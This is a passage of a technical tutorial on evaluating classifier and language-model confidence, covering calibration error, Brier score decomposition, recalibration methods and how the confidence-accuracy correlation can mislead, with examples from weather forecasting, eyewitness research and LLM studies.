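$$\text{skill} = r^2 - \left(r-\frac{\sigma_F}{\sigma_Y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\mu_F-\mu_Y}{\sigma_Y}\right)^2.$$

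Both penalties are zero for a calibrated classifier, so A's skill is its squared correlation, $0.25^2 = 0.06$. B's squared correlation is 0.61, but its penalties are 0.48 and 0.16, which leaves a skill of −0.03. In *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, Murphy and Epstein (1989) therefore interpret the squared correlation as potential rather than actual skill. They tested a weather model's forecasts of atmospheric pressure patterns one to ten days ahead. Beyond about four days, the model's actual skill was well below its potential skill, mainly because it kept predicting weather features that could not be predicted that far ahead.

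Potential skill is of little use to someone who has to act on the uncorrected confidence values. It also measures only what a linear correction could achieve. With more than two confidence levels, accuracy may rise nonlinearly with confidence, and a nonlinear correction can then do better. A linear correction can also produce values below 0 or above 1.

### Reliability diagrams and regression lines

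The most direct check of calibration is a *reliability diagram*, a plot of accuracy against confidence. If the classifier uses only a few confidence values, the analyst plots one point for each. Otherwise, the analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Both of A's points are on the diagonal. B has one point on it, at 0.98, and another far below it, at confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.26.

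A point can be off the diagonal by chance. For $n$ predictions with confidence $p$, the standard error of the accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ if the classifier is calibrated. With 500 predictions at 0.70, accuracy should usually be within 0.04 of the diagonal. With 20, it could be off by 0.20. The diagram should therefore show the number of predictions behind each point, and preferably a band around the diagonal showing the variation expected by chance.

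The choice of bins can also change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams look very different, and one has a sharp spike at a forecast of about 0.25 that is probably noise. They propose letting the data determine the bins instead. They assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and merge neighbouring confidence values wherever the data break this rule.

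Regressing correctness on confidence reduces the diagram to two numbers, an intercept and a slope of $r\sigma_Y/\sigma_F$. A calibrated classifier has intercept 0 and slope 1. A slope below 1 means that the confidence values are too spread out for the differences in accuracy, and a slope above 1, such as B's slope of 9, means that they are too close together.

The line can miss errors that cancel. Suppose a classifier divides its predictions equally among confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and is right on 65%, 60% and 85% of them. The line has slope 1 and intercept 0, and $r$ equals $\sigma_F/\sigma_Y$, yet the classifier is overconfident at 0.7 and underconfident at 0.6 and 0.8. A calibrated classifier must pass this test, but a miscalibrated one can pass it too, so an analyst should also look at the diagram.

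### Expected calibration error

ECE averages the gaps in the reliability diagram. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

B's confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.64 on a quarter of its predictions and matches it on the rest, so its ECE is 0.16. Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. The analyst can find out by adding up the positive and negative gaps separately.

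Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.84 to half its answers and is right on 80% of them, and gives 0.92 to the other half and is right on 96%. With ten equal bins between 0 and 1, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.04. With five, they fall into the same bin, the overconfidence in one group cancels the underconfidence in the other, and the ECE is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can't make the calibration error look larger than it is.

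With limited data, narrow bins have the opposite problem. A bin's accuracy varies by chance, and since ECE takes absolute values, chance variation always adds to it. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) gives an approximation for the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sum_b \sqrt{n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)}.$$

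Here $p_b$ is the confidence in bin $b$. A's expected ECE would be about 0.014 with 1,000 new predictions and about 0.043 with 100. In one of the paper's tests, with 1,000 cases, the expected ECE under perfect calibration rose from 0.019 with five bins to 0.056 with fifty. The measured ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.059, so most of the measured ECE was noise.

This matters because the calibration errors analysts try to detect are often no larger. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) built test data from the predictions of 176 real two-class models, drawing new outcomes from known probabilities so that the true calibration error was known. The median error was only 0.012. Most estimators that, like ECE, use the same data to estimate accuracy and to measure its gap from confidence overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. The paper's own estimator fits a recalibration on part of the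 data and measures how much it improves predictions on the rest. Its estimates are too low on average, but versions of it overestimated the error in only 13% to 34% of trials. An estimate with a low bias is useful as evidence of miscalibration, because a clearly positive value is unlikely to be an artefact of binning.

No single number of bins suits every data set. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias disappears in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions, and cites a proposal to make it proportional to the cube root of the number of predictions. With a constant of one, that would mean ten bins for 1,000 predictions. The bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of predictions. Equal numbers avoid nearly empty bins but may group very different confidence values.

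Language models add another difficulty because they tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and found that going from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13%. Most of the model's answers had a confidence of 90, 95 or 100 on a 100-point scale, so small shifts in the bin boundaries moved large groups of answers into different bins. When a model uses only a few values, giving each value its own bin is simpler.

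An ECE should also come with a margin of error. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) calculates a standard error from the variance $s_b^2$ of correctness minus confidence within each bin:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_b n_b s_b^2}.$$

The formula gives 0.008 for B, so B's ECE of 0.16 is far too large to be due to chance. The formula is less helpful for a classifier like A, because ECE cannot be negative and chance can only raise A's. It is more informative to compare the measured ECE with the value expected under perfect calibration. The paper also checks its results with SmoothECE, which uses smoothing instead of bins.

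Even a perfectly measured ECE is a poor way to rank classifiers, because a constant confidence can get a perfect score. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on tables of real data, including one that ignored its input and always gave the overall frequency of each class. This classifier had the best average rank on a calibration index closely related to ECE, but only three classifiers did worse on log loss, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A model that is nearly always right can also get a low ECE by being highly confident in everything, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out.

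### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score can separate poor calibration from poor discrimination. The usual split is due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy. If a classifier uses confidence $f_k$ for $n_k$ predictions and is right on a fraction $a_k$ of them, and its overall accuracy is $\bar a$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(f_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k n_k(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

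The reliability term is the mean squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is the Brier score of the best constant confidence.

| Classifier | $r$ | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
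|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.160 | 0.165 |
| B with 0.90 relabelled 0.26 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.097 | 0.160 | 0.063 |
| Always 0.8 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

Relabelling removes B's entire reliability term and does not change its resolution. Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives $0.097/0.160 = 0.61$, which is B's $r^2$. This ratio equals $r^2$ whenever accuracy is a straight-line function of confidence, and is larger otherwise.

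Resolution does not depend on whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. Yates gives the example of a market analyst whose stocks always rise when the analyst gives them a 20% chance, and never rise when the analyst gives them 70%. The analyst's resolution is perfect, but the correlation is −1. A report that gives only resolution can therefore hide a negative correlation.

When continuous confidence values are grouped into bins, the three terms do not add up exactly to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the sum also needs two within-bin terms, the variance of the forecasts and their covariance with the outcomes. In 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, leaving these out overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. Small samples also distort the decomposition. Ferro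 and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the usual calculation overestimates the reliability term, for the same reason that ECE is too high. No unbiased version exists, but they offer a correction that reduces the bias.

The terms can also be computed by comparing Brier scores directly. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) defines reliability as the score of the original forecasts minus their score after recalibration, and resolution as the score of a constant forecast minus the score after recalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues adopt this definition with the recalibration from their diagram. At Niamey, the ensemble forecasts of the European weather centre had a Brier score of 0.266, which is worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Recalibration lowered the score to 0.200, so miscalibration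 accounted for 0.066. A statistically adjusted version of the forecasts scored 0.232 before recalibration and 0.214 after it, so the adjustment had improved calibration but lost some discrimination. The recalibrated scores are optimistic because the recalibration was fitted and scored on the same 86 days.

Their method never lets accuracy fall as confidence rises, so it would give Yates's market analyst a discrimination score of zero. When accuracy rises with confidence at every level, as it does for A and B, the method's split is identical to Murphy's.

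### Methods of recalibration

*Temperature scaling* divides a network's raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, $T=2$ lowers the confidence in "frog" from 0.67 to 0.51. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The analyst chooses the temperature that minimises log loss on a set of labelled examples.

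A language model that states its confidence as a number $s$ gives no raw scores, so *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treats $s$ and $1-s$ as the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect". This amounts to dividing the log-odds of $s$, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, by the temperature $T$. On one set of medical questions, the best temperature was an extreme 47.9, which moved the model's stated confidences from between 0.5 and 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.62.

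Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If a model is right less than half the time on answers with near-certain confidence, temperature scaling can only lower that confidence towards 0.5. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this limit for Gemma3-1B, a small model, on a science test. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while a method that could also shift the log-odds reduced it to 0.030.

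B has a similar problem, since its confidence of 0.90 should be 0.26. The temperature with the lowest log loss is about 1.9, which lowers 0.90 to 0.76 and 0.98 to 0.89. This improves the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.132 but worsens the ECE from 0.16 to 0.20, because it also lowers the confidence of the 750 predictions at 0.98, which was already right.

*Platt scaling* adds the missing shift. It computes

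$$F' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell + b)}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{F}{1-F},$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of the original confidence. A logistic regression of correctness on $\ell$ supplies $a$ and $b$. With $b=0$ this is temperature scaling for right-or-wrong outcomes, so there is usually little reason to restrict oneself to a temperature when recalibrating a single confidence value. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reaches this conclusion after finding temperature scaling generally ineffective. For B, $a = 2.91$ and $b = -7.45$ give exactly 0.26 and 0.98.

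*Isotonic regression* assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. It groups predictions by confidence and orders the groups from lowest to highest confidence. Wherever accuracy falls from one group to the next, it merges the two and gives them their combined accuracy, repeating until accuracy no longer falls. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same procedure for their diagrams. In the example with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and accuracies of 65%, 60% and 85%, isotonic regression changes both 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.625, and 0.8 to 0.85.

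Merging leaves fewer distinct confidence values. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, the small models used 20.2 distinct values on average, and isotonic regression reduced these to 5.3. In the worst cases it left only one, so confidence could no longer be used to rank one answer above another. Platt scaling kept all the values distinct, and its ECE was about as good.

### What recalibration does to $r$ and to ranking

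Platt scaling with a positive $a$ keeps predictions in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. It can change $r$ if there are more than two distinct confidence values, because it changes the spacing between them. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of four untrained language models by factors of 5 to 11. The models' AUROC changed by up to 0.003, probably because the researchers fitted a separate curve in each subject area.

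*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes temperature scaling as also keeping the order of predictions by confidence. This is true when the only two outcomes are right and wrong, but only approximately true for classifiers with three or more labels. Suppose a classifier gives one image's three labels probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another's 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. The first prediction has the higher confidence. At $T=2$ the two confidences become 0.46 and 0.51, so the second prediction now has the higher confidence.

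Isotonic regression never reverses the order of confidence values, but it creates ties. In the three-level example, it raises $r$ from 0.18 to 0.23 and AUROC from 0.606 to 0.619 because it merges two levels that were in the wrong order. But resolution falls from 0.0117 to 0.0113, since two groups with different accuracies now share one confidence value. If the original order turned out to be correct on new data, merging the levels would lower AUROC as well.

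No function of the confidence alone can increase resolution, because it adds no information about which answers are right. Recalibration therefore rarely helps a user who only wants to choose the best answers.

### Choosing a method and testing it

The analyst has to test a recalibration on data that wasn't used to fit it. Isotonic regression, for example, makes confidence equal accuracy at every confidence level in its fitting data, so its ECE there is always zero if each level has its own bin, even if the original confidence was random. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) distinguishes recalibration from using isotonic regression to describe existing forecasts, where it is legitimate to fit and measure on the same data.

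An analyst with plenty of labelled predictions can fit a recalibration curve to some of them and test it on the rest. When there are fewer, *cross-fitting* makes better use of the data by dividing them into, say, five parts and recalibrating each part with a curve fitted to the other four. All questions about the same passage should go into the same part. With either method, the result applies only to data like those used for fitting.

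*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. For two-class problems, Platt scaling on log-odds and its close relatives beta calibration and quadratic scaling performed best overall. Isotonic regression and binning methods generally did worse. *CalArena* ranked methods by their improvement in Brier score on test data, because ECE rewards a method that returns the same prediction for every input and so loses all discrimination. Binning methods scored well on ECE but often made the predictions worse overall.

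The benefit depended heavily on the original model. Recalibration clearly helped image classifiers, but on older kinds of tabular model, no method consistently beat leaving the predictions alone. Manokhin and Grønhaug likewise found that the strongest tabular models seldom gained. In their tests, Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of cases, against 67.1% for beta calibration. Where recalibration made predictions worse, part of the reason may be that the models had less training data, because some was set aside for recalibration. In *CalArena*, applying Platt scaling to the probabilities instead of their log-odds made the older tabular models worse.

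*CalArena* did not include language models. In the studies of small language models and of code revision, isotonic regression had about the same ECE as Platt scaling. Platt scaling is a reasonable first choice for a language model's confidence because it has only two parameters and keeps different confidence values different. But the analyst should keep the original values if recalibration does not improve the Brier score on the test data.

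### What to report together

A report on a classifier's confidence should give the number of predictions, the accuracy and the average confidence, followed by $r$ and AUROC for discrimination. For calibration, it should include a reliability diagram with the number of predictions at each point, and the ECE with the bins used and the value expected by chance. The Brier score should appear next to that of a constant confidence, preferably split into its three terms. If the analyst has recalibrated the confidence, the report should show the results before and after, and identify the data used for fitting.

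B's ECE of 0.16 would appear next to about 0.007, the ECE that chance alone would produce on 1,000 predictions with one bin per confidence value.

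## Where the correlation misleads

An analyst can calculate $r$ correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, as happened in research on eyewitnesses. For years, psychologists told American courts that a witness's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy because the correlation between the two was low, and courts in several states changed what judges tell juries. Yet experiments with similarly low correlations show that witnesses who are very confident when they first pick someone from a fair lineup are usually right.

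### The eyewitness dispute

In a typical experiment, participants watch a staged crime and later look at a lineup of six or eight people. The culprit is in about half the lineups. Each participant picks someone or says the culprit isn't there, then rates their confidence. The early correlations of 0 to 0.20 came from pooling all these participants.

Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989), in *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence*, tested whether confidence is more useful for comparing statements by the same witness than for comparing witnesses. They showed 96 students slides of a car hitting a pedestrian, then analysed each student's answers to 38 two-option questions. The students were right 63% of the time. The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.14 across students, calculated for each question, and 0.17 across questions, calculated for each student. The researchers concluded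 that confidence was not a useful guide either to which witness to believe or to which of a witness's statements to believe. The US Supreme Court, however, had named confidence in 1972 as an important indicator of whether an identification was accurate.

An $r$ of 0.17 is weak, but confidence still has some value. Suppose a student gets 63% of questions right, and gives half of all the answers with high confidence and half with low confidence. An $r$ of 0.17 would mean that about 71% of the high-confidence answers were right, compared with 55% of the low-confidence ones. Guessing gives 50%, so a lawyer would have good reason to discount the low-confidence answers.

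Sporer, Penrod and colleagues (1995), in *Choosing, Confidence, and Accuracy*, noted that researchers widely agreed the correlation between witnesses' confidence and accuracy was weak. Their meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.41 for witnesses who picked someone and an average of 0.29 over all witnesses. Wixted and Wells quote four later papers that nevertheless cite the meta-analysis as evidence of a weak relationship.

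Juslin, Olsson and Winman argued in 1996 that even a correlation of 0.41 could understate how useful confidence is, because $r$ is low for calibrated witnesses when most of them are about equally confident. *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses* (Olsson and Juslin, 2002) reported two experiments in which confidence was reasonably well calibrated despite a low $r$. Across studies, $r$ and calibration were only weakly related. However, people who had to identify a voice were overconfident even when the task was easy.

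Accuracy can rise steeply with confidence even when $r$ is low. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, among witnesses who picked someone, those with confidence of 0 to 20% were right 26.6% of the time, and those with confidence of 90 to 100% were right 84.9% of the time. Yet the correlations were only 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people the witnesses had to identify. The most confident witnesses were also somewhat overconfident.

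Wixted and Wells think even 84.9% understates the value of a confident identification in a criminal case. A proper lineup has one suspect and several *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent. A witness who picks a filler has made a mistake, but nobody prosecutes the filler. A jury needs to know how often the suspect is guilty when a witness picks the suspect.

The share of witnesses who are right can be much lower than the share of identified suspects who are guilty. Suppose that, in a study with eight-person lineups, 80 witnesses correctly pick the culprit and 80 others pick someone from a lineup without the culprit. Only half of the 160 witnesses are right. But if the lineups are fair, about one in eight of the mistaken witnesses, or 10, will have picked the innocent suspect. The suspect is then guilty in 80 of the 90 cases where a witness picked the suspect, or 89%.

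Wixted and Wells applied this measure to three of the 30 experiments in the 1995 meta-analysis, the only three whose data they could still get. The average $r$ was 0.37. Accuracy averaged 61% at the lowest confidence level and 97% at the highest. Part of the difference from Brewer and Wells's 84.9% comes from leaving out the fillers. The calculation also assumes that an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do.

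### What courts made of it

In 2005, the Georgia Supreme Court advised judges to stop instructing jurors that they may consider a witness's certainty, citing a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" between certainty and accuracy. Utah's supreme court ruled in 2012 that giving such an instruction was an error. New Jersey adopted an instruction that confidence is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy. Massachusetts's instruction was more careful, warning jurors especially about certainty that the witness did not express at the first identification.

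Courts had good reason to distrust an eyewitness's confidence at trial. By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70% of them. In one of these cases, Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton in 1985 as the man who had raped her. When she first saw his photograph, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy". Police feedback later made her more confident, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison. A jury that ignores confidence altogether also ignores the initial hesitation, which was the best warning of a mistake in this case.

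Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) likewise argue that the field's measures misdirected reform efforts and made confidence seem less useful than it is. But Wixted and Wells limit their own claim to the confidence a witness expresses at the first identification, and only when the police have followed five rules: they include only one suspect in the lineup, ensure that the suspect does not stand out, warn the witness that the culprit may be absent, put an officer in charge who does not know who the suspect is, and record the witness's confidence immediately. If the lineup is unfair, even a very confident witness is much more likely to be wrong, and low confidence is a warning sign in any lineup.

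The 97% also depends on how often the culprit is in the lineup. If police had the right suspect in only one lineup in five, and witnesses behaved as they did in the experiments, the figure would fall to about 89%.

Guilty pleas can lower the accuracy of confident eyewitness identifications much further by the time cases reach trial. In an example from Wixted and Wells, witnesses confidently identify 10,000 suspects, of whom 200 are innocent. All 200 go to trial, but 97% of the 9,800 guilty suspects plead guilty, leaving 294. About 40% of the defendants at trial are then innocent, even though only 2% of the original identifications were wrong. Under other plausible assumptions, 96% of the identifications at trial would be correct. A classifier's high confidence can similarly stop indicating high accuracy if staff settle the easy cases by other means and use the classifier only for the rest.

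### Correlating averages in place of single cases

Wixted and Wells illustrate the effect of averaging with invented data on 30 witnesses who picked someone from a lineup and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Confidence | Witnesses | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Over the 30 witnesses, $r$ is 0.36, and a straight line through the data explains 13% of the variance in correctness. Over the five shares in the last column, $r$ is 0.98, and the line explains 96%. The two lines are almost the same, with accuracy rising by about 13 percentage points per step in both. But averaging removes most of the scatter of individual witnesses around the line, as it does when an analyst calculates $r$ per question.

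Using few bins inflates the correlation further. With two bins that differ in accuracy, the correlation is always 1 or −1. Classifier A, which is calibrated and uses only the confidences 0.7 and 0.9, has a correlation of 1 over bins but 0.25 over single predictions. Even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, five bins of equal size would give a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 40% of the time. Wixted and Wells point out that the correlation could also be perfect even if the most confident witnesses were right only 60% of the time.

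The most confident witnesses in the example are right more than twice as often as the least confident, but the 13% is also easy to misread as a sign that confidence hardly matters. The best remedy is to calculate $r$ from single predictions and report it alongside the accuracy and number of cases at each level of confidence.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

When a model is nearly always right, $r$ tends to be low even if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. Suppose that confidence is roughly normally distributed with the same standard deviation for right and wrong answers, and that the two averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. With accuracy $p$,

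$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1+d^2p(1-p)}}.$$

For $d = 1$ the results are as follows.

| Accuracy | $r$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.76 |

AUROC stays the same because it compares right answers with wrong ones and does not depend on how many there are of each. But $r$ falls when errors are rare, because nearly all the variation in confidence is then among right answers, where it can't help predict correctness. It also falls when right answers are rare, so a model with 5% accuracy would also have an $r$ of 0.21.

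This can reverse a comparison between models. If one model has 95% accuracy and an $r$ of 0.21, and another has 60% accuracy and an $r$ of 0.30, then under the same assumptions their AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.68. The model with the lower $r$ better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Real models and people need not keep the same separation when a task gets easier. In Rahnev's tests on people, $r$ and AUROC both rose. An analyst who compares models of different accuracy should therefore compare their AUROCs. If a publication gives only $r$ and accuracy, the formula can be solved for the separation:

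$$d = \frac{r}{\sqrt{p(1-p)(1-r^2)}}.$$

This assumes normal distributions with equal spread, so it would be a poor approximation for a language model that gives 95% confidence to most of its answers.

### A narrow range of confidence

An $r$ near zero is hard to interpret when confidence hardly varies, as Lee's study of text authorship shows. The three texts were handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee chose them because they go against stereotype, since the youngest writer gave the most formal answer. The table gives each model's results over four versions of the prompt.

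| Model | Average confidence | Standard deviation | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 0.02 |

DeepSeek V4's $r$ of 0.02 is only weak evidence that its confidence is useless rather than weakly informative. With so little variation in confidence, even a calibrated model with the same accuracy would have an $r$ of only about 0.13. The usual 95% interval for DeepSeek's $r$ runs from −0.08 to 0.11, and it should be wider because each session's three answers depend on each other.

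DeepSeek's most serious fault does not show up in $r$. With the plainest prompt, its average confidence was 88%, but it was right 23% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing.

GPT-5.6 Sol had by far the widest range of confidence and still had an $r$ near zero, so a narrow range does not explain all six results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o had clearly negative correlations, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Lee warns that a user who checked only these models' less confident answers would be checking the wrong ones. That conclusion holds for this task, but three texts are too few to support it for others. A model that is always most confident about one particular text, and usually gets it wrong, would have a negative $r$ even if its confidence was sensible on the other two.

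An analyst can also narrow the range of confidence by accident. Suppose the system discarded 500 of classifier A's predictions before anyone checked them, all with confidence 0.5 and half of them right. Over all 1,500 predictions, $r$ would be 0.36, but over the 1,000 that remain it is 0.25. The analyst can correct this by saving and grading a sample of the discarded predictions.

Eyewitness experiments probably have a similar problem. Participants usually all see the same event under similar conditions, so their chances of being right differ less than those of real witnesses. This would keep $r$ low even if people were good at judging how well they remember the event.

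### Pooling easy and hard questions

A test often combines several sets of questions, and a model may be more confident on the easier ones. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.9 to every question in an easy set and is right on 95% of them. It gives 0.6 to every question in a hard set of the same size and is right on 55%. Over all the questions, $r$ is 0.46, even though confidence is constant within each set and so can't separate right answers from wrong ones there. AUROC has the same problem, since it is 0.77 for the pooled questions but 0.5 within each set.

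Pooling can also hide information. In this second example, the model is more confident on the harder set, and each row covers a quarter of the questions.

| Set | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70 | 85% |
| Easy | 0.80 | 95% |
| Hard | 0.85 | 40% |
| Hard | 0.95 | 50% |

The correlation $r$ is 0.17 within the easy set and 0.10 within the hard set, but −0.34 over all the questions. A user who trusted the most confident answers would mostly be trusting answers to hard questions.

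Whether the pooled $r$ is the right measure depends on what the user knows. If questions arrive in a mixed stream without labels, confidence that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones is still useful. But a user who works with one set, or who can already tell which questions are hard, learns nothing from that confidence. The analyst should give $r$ for each set. To get a single figure, the analyst can subtract each set's average confidence from its confidence values and each set's accuracy from its correctness values, then correlate the differences. For the second example this gives 0.12.

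Confidence can adjust well to one kind of difficulty and poorly to another, so it is also worth checking whether the same confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in every set. Wixted and Wells report several experiments in which this was roughly true of eyewitnesses. For example, witnesses who saw a lineup after a week were less accurate overall than those who saw one immediately, but confident witnesses were equally accurate in both groups. In a different kind of test, with no lineup, the accuracy of confident answers fell to about 70% when the witness had been very far away.

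Calibration scores also have problems when they combine questions on different topics. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, examined a four-year tournament with hundreds of questions about elections, wars, financial markets and disease. Competitors updated their forecasts daily, so the organisers first averaged the scores within each question. Otherwise, questions open for months would have counted far more than those that closed within a week.

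The usual split of the Brier score into calibration and discrimination also needs a base rate for each answer option. A base rate makes sense for "rain", but not for an "option A" that stands for peace in one question and a stock price in another. Reordering the options changes both scores even if the forecasts stay the same. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the scores over many orderings. Scoring only the confidence in the chosen answer avoids this problem, since "right" means the same thing for every question, but it doesn't remove differences in difficulty between questions.

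### Correlating people, models or tasks

Some studies calculate each person's average confidence and accuracy, then correlate the two across people. This tests whether confident people are more accurate than hesitant ones, not whether each person's confident answers are more accurate than their hesitant ones.

Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev (2022), in *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy*, measured whether more confident people are also more accurate, using 213 datasets with 9,132 participants. The average correlation was 0.22 overall, 0.35 for memory tasks and 0.13 for perception tasks. They interpret this correlation as a measure of how similarly people use the confidence scale, and as largely unrelated to how well each person can tell right answers from wrong ones.

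In an extreme case, suppose Ann gives confidence 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong, and Ben gives 0.6 when right and 0.5 when wrong. Each person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so $r$ is 1 for both. If Ann is right 60% of the time and Ben 80%, their average confidences are 0.86 and 0.58, so someone who compared Ann's confidence with Ben's would usually choose the less accurate adviser.

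Jin and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.08 when participants rated their confidence on a continuous scale, compared with 0.26 when they chose from a few levels. The researchers speculate that this may be because people interpret a continuous scale in more varied ways. They still advise following the more confident of two friends when nothing else is known about them.

The same advice would have failed badly for the six language models in Lee's study. With the plainest prompt, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the models was about −0.5. DeepSeek V4 had the highest average confidence and the lowest accuracy. Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy and the second-lowest average confidence, after GPT-5.6 Sol. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that choosing a model by its average confidence is risky.

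Correlations across tasks can also conflict with results for single answers. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) tested three small Qwen models on seven multiple-choice tasks. It measured how well each model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and whether the model's average confidence was higher on the tasks where it was more accurate.

| Model | AUROC, single answers | ECE, single answers | Rank correlation, seven tasks |
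|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.681 | 0.331 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.756 | 0.238 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.787 | 0.069 | 0.857 |

Qwen3-4B has better discrimination and calibration than Qwen3-1.7B, but its average confidence ranks the seven tasks by accuracy slightly less well. This difference is weak evidence, because swapping two neighbours in the confidence ranking of so few tasks can change the correlation by as much. A rank correlation over seven tasks also has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and only Qwen3.5-4B's does. Still, the result shows that good scores on single answers do not guarantee a good ranking of tasks.

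Grading a few of a model's answers may give a better estimate of its accuracy on a new task than reading its confidence. Cho and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's mean confidence on a task differed from its accuracy by 0.235 on average, while an estimate from 16 graded answers was off by 0.079. Qwen3.5-4B's confidence was off by 0.059, slightly better than an estimate from 16 answers but worse than one from 64.

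An analyst should therefore calculate the correlation over whatever the user has to choose between.

### Curves, outliers and confident errors

Because $r$ measures a straight-line relationship, it can miss a pattern in which accuracy first falls and then rises with confidence. Suppose a classifier gives confidences of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 to equal numbers of predictions and is right on 90%, 50% and 90% of them, respectively. $r$ is 0 and AUROC is 0.5, even though the predictions at 0.75 are the ones to check. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy at that level would raise $r$ to 0.45. A reliability diagram makes this pattern easy to see.

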